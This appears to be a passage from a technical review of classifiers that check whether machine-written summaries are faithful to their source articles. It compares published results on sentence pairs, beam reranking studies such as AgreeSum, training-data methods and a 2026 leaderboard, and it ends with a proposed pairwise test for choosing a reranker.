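Falke and colleagues released the sentence pairs, which became a common test for new classifiers. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, used them to test whether classifiers depend on shortcuts. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, first on MNLI alone and then on MNLI and ANLI. People had written the ANLI examples to fool existing classifiers, which should make shortcuts less useful. RoBERTa's share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 78.6% to 82.6%, five pairs short of the 83.9% that people scored. BERT also gained four points, and XLNet gained less than two.

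This result favours the shortcut explanation over the change of domain, because most ANLI passages come from Wikipedia and few come from news. Barrantes and Herudek show that better training data can correct many sentence-level mistakes, but they did not rerank any summaries, so their results do not show whether the resulting classifier would choose better summaries from a beam.

Other researchers tried different kinds of checker on the pairs. Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC, a BERT classifier trained on the artificial FactCC data. Wang and colleagues tested QAGS, which generates questions from a summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, built DAE, a classifier that separately judges each grammatical link between two words, such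 as a verb and its subject. They also tried a rule that counts how many of a summary sentence's links occur in the source sentence. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, showed both sentences to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and asked which was more consistent with the source.

| Checker | Pairs in the right order | Tested by |
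|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 64.1% | Falke and colleagues |
| ESIM, SNLI | 67.6% | Falke and colleagues |
| FactCC | 70.0% | Kryściński and colleagues |
| BERT, MNLI | 71.3% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| QAGS | 72.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT, MNLI | 72.3% | Goyal and Durrett |
| Rule that counts shared grammatical links | 74.8% | Goyal and Durrett |
| BERT, MNLI and ANLI | 75.3% | Barrantes and Herudek |
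| RoBERTa, MNLI | 78.3% | Goyal and Durrett |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 78.6% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| XLNet, MNLI | 79.4% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| XLNet, MNLI and ANLI | 81.0% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| ELECTRA, MNLI | 82.0% | Goyal and Durrett |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and ANLI | 82.6% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| DAE | 83.6% | Goyal and Durrett |
| Crowdworkers | 83.9% | Falke and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.2% | Luo and colleagues |

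With 373 pairs, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of the last few rows could easily be due to chance.

Three teams tested BERT with the same kind of training data, and the two later teams scored seven to eight points higher than Falke and colleagues. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain the gap, but Goyal and Durrett provide a likely reason. As they trained an ELECTRA classifier on MNLI, its accuracy on MNLI rose steadily while its accuracy on the summary pairs fluctuated. Two classifiers with nearly equal MNLI scores can therefore differ considerably on summaries, depending on when training stopped. The later BERT results also make the comparisons in the FactCC and QAGS papers look less impressive, because both papers used the earlier figure of 64.1%. Against the later figures, FactCC scores slightly below an ordinary MNLI classifier, and QAGS only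 equals it.

The rule's result is probably the most informative in the table. The rule has no model of meaning beyond a grammatical parser, yet it beat every BERT classifier trained on MNLI alone. The summariser that produced these pairs stays close to the article, and its errors often break a link between words in the source sentence, which is exactly what the rule checks for. The rule would work much less well on XSum, where a faithful summary may share few links with its source. Checking individual links also improved a trained classifier. When Goyal and Durrett trained two ELECTRA models on equal amounts of data derived from MNLI, the one that classified single links ordered 78.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the one that classified whole sentences.

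Barrantes and Herudek looked at the pairs that their best RoBERTa classifier still got wrong. In about two thirds of them, the probability for the correct sentence was more than 0.9 times that for the incorrect one. The classifier gave the incorrect sentence a much higher probability in only five pairs. In one, a man named Saleh had described a masked militant who appeared in beheading videos, but the incorrect sentence said that Saleh appeared in them. Another of the five is hard to call a factual error, since the "correct" and "incorrect" sentences differ only in whether a French party alliance won "the departmental elections" or "departmental elections". Doubtful labels like this may account for some of the 16% of pairs that people got wrong, and they make a score above 84% less meaningful.

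GPT-3.5 had an easier task than the others in one respect, because it was given both sentences at once, whereas an entailment classifier scores each one separately. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an article reported that people on welfare payments had provided half of a rental company's income, and a summary left out "half of". The model accepted that summary when asked about it alone, but when asked to choose between it and a correct sentence, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. Answers that called both sentences consistent, or both inconsistent, counted as failures, so lucky guesses on ties did not contribute to the 85.2%. Direct comparison could also be used for reranking, but comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 calls instead of 16.

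### Choosing among four different systems

Maynez and colleagues tested selection on 500 XSum articles, using one summary per article from each of four systems instead of candidates from beam search. Humans had already labeled these summaries for faithfulness. The team trained BERT-Large on MultiNLI and used it to pick the summary that the article was most likely to entail. They then trained it further on the human labels, treating faithful summaries as entailed and all others as neutral, and used cross-validation to keep training and test articles separate.

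| Selection | Faithful | Faithful or factual | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best single system | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
| BERT-Large, MultiNLI | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
| BERT-Large, MultiNLI and faithfulness labels | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

Using the first selector gave about 23 more faithful summaries in 500 than the best single system. Picking a system at random for each article would have given 23.5% faithful summaries, the average of the four systems, which is eight points lower than the classifier's result. Maynez and colleagues do not report how many summaries improved and how many got worse, so a sign test isn't possible. Treating the two results as separate samples of 500 articles gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the 4.6-point difference, but both come from the same articles, so a paired test might well give a smaller value.

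The classifier was useful here even though it was trained on sentence pairs and read whole articles, a combination that did badly on CNN/DailyMail. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, more than twice the correlation for ROUGE. This may be partly because the pool came from four systems with different designs, which make different errors, and a rough score can be enough to tell very different summaries apart. Candidates from one beam may differ by only a word or two, as the sentence pairs do.

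The drop in ROUGE-1 also comes largely from the pool. The other three systems scored between 30.0 and 32.3, so any selector that sometimes chose their summaries was likely to lower the average. Reranking one system's beam might lower ROUGE-1 less. Still, Maynez and colleagues warn that entailment scores are easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence, and they advise reporting them with a measure such as ROUGE.

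Training on the faithfulness labels raised faithfulness by only 0.2 points, or one summary in 500, but it recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE-1. The labels covered 2,500 summaries, and Maynez and colleagues expected larger gains from more data.

The early studies give some reason to think that an MNLI-style classifier can pick out more faithful summaries from a small or varied pool. For a full beam, the only direct evidence is ESIM's inconclusive result on 100 articles. None of these researchers reranked a full beam with BERT or one of its successors and had people judge the chosen summaries, so their work does not show that MNLI-style classifiers fail at the task.

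## Reranking with a classifier trained on articles and their summaries

Pang and colleagues reranked full beams with an entailment classifier trained on whole articles, and had people judge the summaries chosen before and after reranking. Raters found the reranked summaries better supported by the articles for three of the four summarisers and slightly less well supported for the fourth. But the largest gain is bigger than reranking could have produced, so the ratings must be quite noisy.

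### A summary that four articles support

AgreeSum's task is to write one summary that every article in a small cluster supports. In one example, four articles covered the National Football League's plans for playing during the coronavirus pandemic. All four supported a summary that the league would play. Another system wrote that the league's commissioner had sent fans a letter about the plans, which was true but not supported by any article that left out the letter. A third system incorrectly wrote that the league had cancelled the rest of the season. Low support in AgreeSum can therefore mean either a hallucination or a correct detail that only some of the articles mention.

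The summaries in the dataset come from Wikipedia's Current Events Portal, where editors write short news items and usually link an article to each. Pang and colleagues excluded the linked article, because its wording might be too close to the summary, and used automatic clustering to find up to eight similar articles. For 1,025 summaries, five trained annotators judged each article-summary pair on whether the article contained all the information in the summary, and the majority vote determined the label. This produced 7,750 labelled pairs, about half of them positive.

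Because people wrote all of these summaries, an unsupported pair is usually an article and an accurate summary that includes a detail missing from the article. A classifier can learn from such pairs to detect missing information, but they contain few of the mistakes that summarisation models typically make, such as giving a verb the wrong subject.

### T5, PEGASUS and RoBERTa as classifiers

Pang and colleagues tried three pretrained models on the labelled pairs. T5 is a general model trained on a mixture of language tasks. PEGASUS is a summarisation model pretrained on 1.5 billion news articles, and they added a small classifier on top of its encoder.

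| Classifier | Tuned on AgreeSum labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | Yes | 81.3% |
| T5-small | Yes | 79.5% |
| PEGASUS encoder | Yes | About 68% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | No | Failed, mostly answering "not entailed" |

About half the pairs were positive, so a classifier that always predicted "not entailed" would be right about half the time. RoBERTa may have failed partly because its premises were whole articles instead of single sentences.

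It is harder to tell how much the new labels helped T5. The paper also reports 79.1% for "vanilla" T5-large and 76.4% for "vanilla" T5-small, but doesn't define "vanilla". If it means T5 before tuning on AgreeSum, the labels added only two or three points. If it means T5 tuned on AgreeSum without the earlier mixture of tasks, the mixture added those points and the labels may account for most of T5's accuracy. The second reading seems more likely, because an untuned T5-small probably wouldn't reach 76.4% on whole articles. But the labels alone were not enough, since PEGASUS was trained on the same ones and reached only 68%. Training the PEGASUS classifier on MNLI first did not help either.

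With an accuracy of 81.3%, T5-large gets nearly one label in five wrong. If its errors were independent, it would label all four articles in a cluster correctly only 44% of the time.

### Choosing from a beam of 8 or 16

The summariser produced 8 or 16 candidates by beam search. For each of the four articles, T5-large labelled each candidate 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the candidate's entailment score was the mean of its four labels. Beam probability broke ties, so the system replaced the beam's top candidate only if T5-large labelled another candidate as supported by more of the articles.

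Pang and colleagues applied this step to four summarisers, all versions of PEGASUS:

- B1 learned from single articles and their summaries.
- B2 learned from several articles joined into one input.
- B3 had B1's training followed by B2's.
- ASM had also been trained against an entailment classifier.

The test set had 150 clusters of four articles, all more recent than the training data, so each system had 600 article-summary pairs. Three raters judged whether the article in each pair supported the summary. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the majority found support.

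| Summariser | Beam size | T5, before | T5, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 8 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 56.8 |
| B2 | 8 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 58.3 |
| B3 | 8 | 49.7 | 53.7 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| ASM | 8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| ASM | 16 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 63.8 |

T5-large was used both to choose the summaries and to score them, so reranking was very unlikely to lower its scores. Even a classifier that labelled pairs at random would show an improvement if the same labels were used for both steps. Only the human evaluation figures can show whether reranking worked.

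The next table gives results for whole clusters, as percentages of the 150 summaries. The language column shows how many summaries the raters considered coherent and free of errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation.

| Summariser | Reranking | All four articles support it (T5) | All four support it (humans) | No article supports it (humans) | Good language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | 22.7 | 20.1 | 6.0 | 90.0 |
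| B1 | Beam of 8 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 6.0 | 93.3 |
| B2 | None | 23.3 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 92.0 |
| B2 | Beam of 8 | 23.3 | 34.2 | 18.1 | 95.3 |
| B3 | None | 22.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 |
| B3 | Beam of 8 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 13.4 | 94.0 |
| ASM | None | 30.7 | 39.1 | 8.8 | 96.0 |
| ASM | Beam of 8 | 40.0 | 37.0 | 10.9 | 91.3 |
| ASM | Beam of 16 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 11.9 | 90.0 |

### How much of the change is noise

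If the 600 judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points for a percentage near 50% and about 3 for the difference between two such percentages. They are not independent, because each summary accounts for four of them. With independent judgements, a support rate of 58.3% would mean that all four articles supported a summary 11.6% of the time, but the actual figure for B2 after reranking was 34.2%. Allowing for this dependence, the standard error is roughly 3 points for a single percentage and 4 for a difference.

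B1's gain of 2.8 points and ASM's loss of 2.7 could therefore easily be due to chance. B2's gain of 9.3 points and B3's of 8.6 are slightly more than two standard errors, so they would barely pass a conventional significance test.

B2's gain also seems too large for reranking to explain. By T5's count, reranking raised B2's support from 50.8% to 53.2%, or 14 more positive labels out of 600. Each replacement had to add at least one positive label, so reranking can have changed at most 14 of the 150 summaries, or 56 article-summary pairs. The human count rose by 56, which reranking could explain only if all 14 discarded summaries had support from none of their articles and all 14 replacements had support from every one.

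The cluster-level results rule out even this. According to the raters, the share of B2's summaries that all four articles supported rose by 12 points, or about 18 summaries, but fewer summaries than that can have changed. T5 measured no change in that share. The raters judged each version of the system separately, so some of them must have given different verdicts on identical summaries.

If people had agreed with T5 about the replacements, reranking would have added 14 positive judgements. The other 42 would have come from rating the same summaries again, a shift of 7 points with no change in the text. A shift of this size could create or hide any of the other differences in the tables.

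B3's gain is possible but doubtful. After reranking, T5 assigned 24 more positive labels and the raters assigned 52 more. It would be odd for people to find more than twice as much improvement as the classifier whose scores were used to pick the summaries. The score also doesn't account for repetition, as one published example shows. B3's original summary of a story about late-night television shows recording without an audience made the same statement three times. Reranking replaced it with a longer summary that made the statement four times.

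None of the human results is therefore reliable evidence that reranking helped, but they are noisy enough that they could have missed a real gain of two to five points, the size reported for T5 with a beam of 8.

### Hallucination and language quality

The share of summaries that no single article supports is the closest measure to a hallucination rate, though it would also include summaries that combined facts from two articles. By the raters' judgement, this share stayed the same for B1, fell by 1.4 points for B2 and 6.6 points for B3, and rose for ASM. With 150 summaries per system, none of these changes reaches two standard errors.

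ASM's results show a pattern that often appears when a system optimises too hard for an imperfect score. Before reranking, T5's estimate of article-level support was 3.2 points below the human one. After reranking, it was 4.9 points above with a beam of 8 and 6.7 points above with a beam of 16. The reranker may have been choosing candidates that T5 wrongly accepted, and a larger beam contains more of them. ASM's training against a similar classifier may have made this worse by leaving fewer improvements that such a classifier can recognise. The ratings are noisy, so this is only a plausible reading.

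ASM's language rating also fell, from 96.0% before reranking to 91.3% with a beam of 8 and 90.0% with a beam of 16, as the number of summaries with language problems rose from 6 of 150 to 13 and then 15. The entailment score does not measure grammar, so a decline would not be surprising. The six-point drop is about two standard errors, but B1's and B2's ratings rose by 3.3 points each, so reranking does not seem to harm language in general.

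Reranking changed the share of three-word sequences copied from the articles by less than two percentage points for every system, so its higher T5 scores did not come from choosing more extractive summaries.

Pang and colleagues also used T5-large to choose among the first sentences of the four articles. Raters found support in 65.1% of the resulting pairs, about as many as for ASM and 11 points more than for B1 without reranking. Each candidate was supported by at least its own article, and the four sentences came from different writers. The paper does not compare this method with picking a first sentence at random, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the classifier.

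### Differences from the earlier MNLI-style work

AgreeSum's human scores mostly rose, whereas Falke and colleagues got an inconclusive result with ESIM and Maynez and colleagues got a small gain with BERT-Large. The three studies differ in almost every respect, so this comparison doesn't show that the article-summary labels made the difference. The average premise lengths in the table come from Mishra and colleagues.

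| | Falke and colleagues | Maynez and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ESIM | BERT-Large | T5-large |
| Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | Mixture of tasks, then AgreeSum |
| Premises in training | 14 words on average | 22 words on average | Mostly whole articles in AgreeSum |
| Candidates | 100 from one beam | One from each of four systems | 8 or 16 from one beam |
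| Source | One CNN/DailyMail article | One XSum article | Four articles about one event |
| Size of the human test | 100 articles | 500 articles | 150 clusters |

Pang and colleagues give two reasons for expecting their classifier to work better than earlier ones. T5's pretraining included tasks with article-length inputs, and they then tuned it on article-summary pairs. Both reasons are reasonable, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. T5's mixture of tasks also included MNLI, so the classifier was not entirely independent of MNLI-style training.

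Pang and colleagues never reranked their beams with an MNLI-style classifier, so RoBERTa's failure to classify the labelled pairs does not show how well it would have ranked candidates. A classifier that gives every summary a low probability of entailment can still give the faithful ones slightly higher probabilities than the rest. Converting the probabilities into binary labels removes these differences, because every candidate then scores 0 and the beam's first choice is kept.

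### Both kinds of classifier on the same candidates

The test by Utama and colleagues on the 107 CNN/DailyMail articles from the 2019 study comes closest to a direct comparison. Mishra and colleagues used the same articles to test whether a classifier needs to be trained on long premises.

To get long premises, they converted reading-comprehension tests into entailment data. The passage became the premise, and each possible answer, combined with the question, became a hypothesis. They then trained RoBERTa to give the highest score to the hypothesis with the right answer. This training data contained no article-summary pairs. In the table, the classifiers processed the whole article at once unless marked otherwise in the first column.

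| Training data | Premises in training | Correct first choices | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam order) | – | 57.9% | Falke and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | 22 words | 49.5% | Mishra and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, article split into sentences | 22 words | 66.4% | Mishra and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, article split into sentences | 22 words | 68.0% | Utama and colleagues |
| CosmosQA | 75 words | 49.5% | Mishra and colleagues |
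| DREAM | 110 words | 68.2% | Mishra and colleagues |
| MultiRC | 252 words | 67.2% | Mishra and colleagues |
| RACE | 271 words | 75.7% | Mishra and colleagues |
| MultiNLI and DocNLI | Sentences and documents | 53.6% | Utama and colleagues |
| MultiNLI and FactCC | Sentences and news articles | 67.3% | Utama and colleagues |
| MultiNLI and Falsesum | Sentences and news articles | 72.9% | Utama and colleagues |

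The best article-summary classifier, trained with Falsesum, beat the whole-article MultiNLI classifier in the table by 23 points, but it beat the two MultiNLI classifiers that processed the article one sentence at a time by only five to seven points. On 107 articles, the percentage for each of these classifiers has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the smaller advantage could be due to chance. FactCC did no better than the sentence-by-sentence MultiNLI classifiers.

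RoBERTa trained on RACE, a collection of school exam questions, did best, with 81 correct first choices against 78 for Falsesum. It also correctly ordered 86.6% of the 373 sentence pairs from the 2019 study, compared with 83.9% for people. Training on summaries is evidently not essential. RACE may have helped because its premises are long and because its task, picking the best of several hypotheses for one passage, is very close to what a reranker does.

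The kind of error in the training examples seems to matter more than the length of the premises. DocNLI has long premises, and part of it consists of news summaries in which a language model replaced words or sentences, yet the classifier trained with it did worse than the beam's own order. To make Falsesum, Utama and colleagues trained a model to fill gaps in correct summaries with wrong phrases, either taken from elsewhere in the article or invented. The average score on four benchmarks fell by 5.0 points when they left out the examples with phrases from the article, but by only 2.2 when they left out those with invented phrases. They attribute this to the benchmarks, where most errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries are intrinsic, meaning that they misuse material from the article.

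AgreeSum's labels may have a weakness as training data for a single-article reranker, because their negative examples mostly involve information that the article lacks, which resembles extrinsic hallucination. But a summariser that stays close to the article's wording more often makes errors by rearranging what is there. FactCC has a related problem. Utama and colleagues tested a classifier trained with FactCC on summaries that copied about 90% of their content from the article, and found that it accepted most of the false ones and did little better than guessing.

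Results on error detection also suggest that splitting the article can matter as much as training on article-summary pairs. SummaC's sentence-by-sentence scorer, which needs no training on summaries, had higher balanced accuracy than FactCC on all six benchmarks tested, by 0.8 to 19.6 points. Luo and colleagues reproduce these figures from the SummaC paper by Laban and colleagues.

For now, the clearest advantage of an article-summary classifier is speed, because it can score a candidate in one call instead of one for every pair of sentences. But the 107 articles average 738 words, so a classifier that accepts 512 tokens can process only about the first half of a typical article in that call.

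### Later reranking studies with human ratings

No study appears to have reranked the same beams with both kinds of classifier and then had people judge the chosen summaries. The later studies that come closest used scorers built for summaries but didn't compare them with an MNLI-style classifier.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, reranked beams of 10 from the summariser BART. They combined four automatic faithfulness scores, including FactCC and DAE, and set the weights to match human judgements. They argued that improving a single score often worsens the others. On 200 XSum articles, the share of summaries without factual errors, by majority vote of three raters, rose from 43.5% to 49.5%. This gain amounts to 12 summaries, and its standard error is about 5 points if the two sets of ratings are treated as separate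 samples. On CNN/DailyMail, where almost all summaries were already free of factual errors, the share rose from 98.0% to 98.5%.

Their automatic results on XSum look much stronger, and the average FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 40.1. But FactCC was part of the score used to choose the summaries, so this gain has the same weakness as T5's grades in AgreeSum. Wan and colleagues justified their choice of scorers by citing the increase in errors in the 2019 study, but they mistakenly attributed it to that study's best-ranking model.

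In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) trained BERT on articles and candidate summaries to reproduce the rankings that existing quality measures would give. Reranking consistently raised scores on those measures. But after a human evaluation, the researchers advised caution with highly abstractive summaries, because the measures were not yet reliable enough for such summaries.

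Choosing summaries with one scorer and grading them with another keeps a scorer from grading its own choices, without the need to hire raters. Soetedjo and colleagues chose CNN/DailyMail summaries with FENICE, which compares a summary with its source, and graded them with Yang and colleagues' FIZZ. The FIZZ score rose from 39.4 to 55.8 with candidates from random sampling, but only from 68.4 to 68.9 with candidates from a variant of beam search designed to produce varied candidates. FENICE and FIZZ work on similar principles and may share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than human judgement.

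## Choosing and testing a classifier today

Most classifiers for this task start from similar pretrained models and differ mainly in their training examples. Faithful summaries are easy to collect, but reliably labeled unfaithful ones are scarce, so researchers usually generate them.

### Building a classifier

Kryściński and colleagues used rules to generate the training examples for FactCC. They took single sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles and translated them into another language and back to get faithful paraphrases. For unfaithful versions, they swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", an error few summarisers would make. A BERT model trained on these examples reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, while BERT trained on MNLI did little better than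 guessing.

Falsesum's errors are more plausible. Utama and colleagues first trained a small T5 model to restore phrases missing from real summaries. They then withheld the correct phrases, and the model turned "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used mistakes that summarisers had actually made. They trained five T5 models of different sizes on XSum and ran them on CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, labelled the 1.4 million summaries for faithfulness. It labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries unfaithful and 14% of the largest model's. Experts who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 89.

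They also compared the methods by adding 100,000 examples from each to ANLI and training the same 11-billion-parameter T5 model on each combined dataset. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the chance (in percent) that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
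| ANLI and DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| ANLI and FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

All the added summary examples came from CNN/DailyMail articles, and Falsesum gained a lot on that dataset but lost almost ten points on XSum. TrueTeacher had an advantage in this test, though, because its summarisers were trained on XSum. The safest inference is that a classifier's training examples should resemble the summaries it will score. Labels matter about as much. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Falsesum examples with FLAN-PaLM, the average over the original test sets rose from 80.8 to 85.3.

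AlignScore's developers converted data from several language tasks, such as entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection, into one format and trained a single model on 4.7 million examples to judge whether one text supports another. *MiniCheck* describes an approach that uses only 14,000 synthetic examples. In one of its two procedures, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination, and then writes a document that includes all of these sentences. Leaving out one of them gives an almost identical document that no longer supports the claim. Further training on the synthetic examples raised AlignScore's average on ten datasets from 70.4% to 72.7%.

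Other scorers change the input to an existing entailment classifier or the way its output is used. SummaC's simpler version is the max-then-mean score. The other version counts the source sentences in each band of entailment scores and passes those counts to a trained layer. The published results for the simpler version are probably too high, because its developers told Glover and colleagues that they had tuned the thresholds on the test data.

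FIZZ and FENICE check atomic facts instead of sentences. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, checking atomic facts took two to four times as much computation. It improved AlignScore by 1.1 points and GPT-4 by 0.3, but lowered the best MiniCheck model's score by 1.4.

The last option is to ask a large language model whether the source supports the summary. This needs no training data, but each call costs much more.

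### Accuracy, size and cost in late 2026

The most useful public comparison is LLM-AggreFact. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, covers 11 datasets of documents, claims and human labels, and ranks models by their average balanced accuracy across them. In 2024, when there were ten datasets, GPT-4 led with 75.3%, the best MiniCheck model scored 74.7% and the simpler SummaC scored 67.9%.

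Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the standings on 15 November 2026 and add their own system, which combines three commercial models. Four of the other systems in the table are decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. The remaining figures come from three other sources: *HalluGuard* (2025) for Qwen3-32B, a general language model; Bespoke Labs' *bespoke minicheck* for the company's own checker; and *Benchmarks*, a page by the software project Anulum, for FactCG's size and average.

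| System | Parameters | Average | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not published | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
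| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | – | – |
| FactCG-DeBERTa-L | 0.4 billion | 77.2% | 70.1% | – |

One-point differences mean little here, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide. FactCG scores within 2.3 points of the leaders with about one seventieth as many parameters as the 27-billion-parameter models. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, do not name the models it uses, so nobody else can rerun the test.

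The CNN/DailyMail column matters most for reranking multi-sentence summaries, and it shows little progress. The best MiniCheck model scored 69.9% on these summaries in 2024, slightly more than any decision model in the table. Only 57 of the 558 summaries are unfaithful. Two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested separately caught 21 and 19 of them, while GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that the better of the two got wrong, and in eight of these it found the error by checking one sentence at a time. Splitting summaries into sentences is therefore still worth doing with the newest classifiers. However, a general frontier model scored 75.0% on a sample of these summaries without splitting.

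Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the same benchmark.

| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted, of 198 | 46 | 28 |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

At these prices, checking 16 three-sentence candidates one sentence at a time would cost about a fifth of a cent per article with Jev and 43 cents with Astra. Astra was clearly stricter, though the two were nearly tied in accuracy. Astra's interface also does not return token probabilities, which is a drawback for reranking because a system that gets only a yes or no for each sentence will have many ties to break.

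A sensible shortlist would include FactCG, which has a permissive licence and runs on modest hardware, and one of the larger decision models. A frontier model is worth adding if the volume is low. (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is free for non-commercial use only.)

### Benchmark accuracy is the wrong test for a reranker

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a classifier with a fixed threshold separates faithful from unfaithful summaries of different documents, but a reranker has to rank near-identical summaries of one document correctly. The invented scores below illustrate how a classifier can do much better at one of these tasks than the other.

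| | Article 1, faithful | Article 1, unfaithful | Article 2, faithful | Article 2, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Classifier Y | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Suppose a benchmark contains only the faithful summary of article 1 and the unfaithful summary of article 2, and the threshold is 0.5. Classifier Y labels both correctly and classifier X labels both incorrectly. As a reranker, X would choose the faithful summary for both articles and Y for neither.

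A classifier can end up like Y by relying on a clue, such as how much a summary copies from its source, that varies between documents but hardly at all within a pool. Utama and colleagues cite evidence that FactCC works well only on test sets where heavily copied summaries tend to be faithful and rephrased ones tend not to be. Candidates from one beam usually copy to a similar degree, so this clue is of little use for ranking them.

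ROC-AUC is a better guide than accuracy because it measures ordering and needs no threshold. But most of the pairs it compares are summaries of two different documents, so Y could do well on it too. Benchmarks can also discard the pairing in their source data. For example, the SummaC benchmark includes the 2019 study's pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which classifiers had to put in order, but treats each sentence as a separate yes-or-no question (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *QAFactEval*).

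The scores may also be too coarse for ranking candidates. According to *MiniCheck*, most fact-checkers return values near the ends of their range. This hardly affects accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but a reranker's 16 candidates may all score above 0.98.

### A test on pairs from one's own pools

A better test uses pairs of candidates from the same pool that differ in a single fact, where one is faithful and the other is not. It measures the share of pairs in which the classifier scores the faithful candidate higher. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) calls this pairwise ranking accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. That paper, which grades answers to questions, also reports the figure separately for answers of neighbouring grades, since a good result on easy pairs can hide a poor one on hard pairs.

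1. Run the summariser on a few hundred documents of the intended kind, with the intended beam size, and keep every candidate.
2. Look for pairs that differ in one fact. Have two people compare each pair with the source, and drop the pairs on which they disagree.
3. Record the type of error in each pair.
4. Score both candidates with the same premise length, sentence splitting and formula that the reranker will use.
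5. Count the pairs in which the faithful candidate scores higher. Break ties by the summariser's probability, as the reranker would.
6. Count how often the summariser's probability alone picks the faithful candidate. The classifier has to beat this figure, which may well be above 50%.

The pairs should come from the real pools because other pairs are likely to be easier. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that two outputs from one beam search were more alike than outputs from different decoding methods. Labelling also needs care. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdworkers, found their agreement too low, and labelled the test data themselves.

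The examples below show the main types of error, using an invented source sentence: "Ana Ruiz said on Monday that Northfield would not sell its 12 old buses to Harwick".

| Error type | Faithful candidate | Unfaithful candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruiz: Northfield will keep its buses | Diaz: Northfield will keep its buses |
| Number | Northfield to keep 12 old buses | Northfield to keep 20 old buses |
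| Negation | Northfield will not sell buses to Harwick | Northfield will sell buses to Harwick |
| Who did what | Northfield will not sell buses to Harwick | Harwick will not sell buses to Northfield |

An overall figure can hide a complete failure on one error type. The last type, in which subject and object are swapped, needs particular attention because both candidates contain the same words. FactCC's rules never make this swap, so its training data contains few direct examples of such errors. A further row for certainty ("may close" against "will close") would be useful for news. The overall figure should weight each error type by its frequency in the real pools. In the summaries that Kryściński and colleagues studied, wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors, and negation errors were rarer.

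With 100 pairs of one type and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal a serious weakness but too small to distinguish two good classifiers. A better way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same pairs and apply a sign test to the pairs where they disagree.

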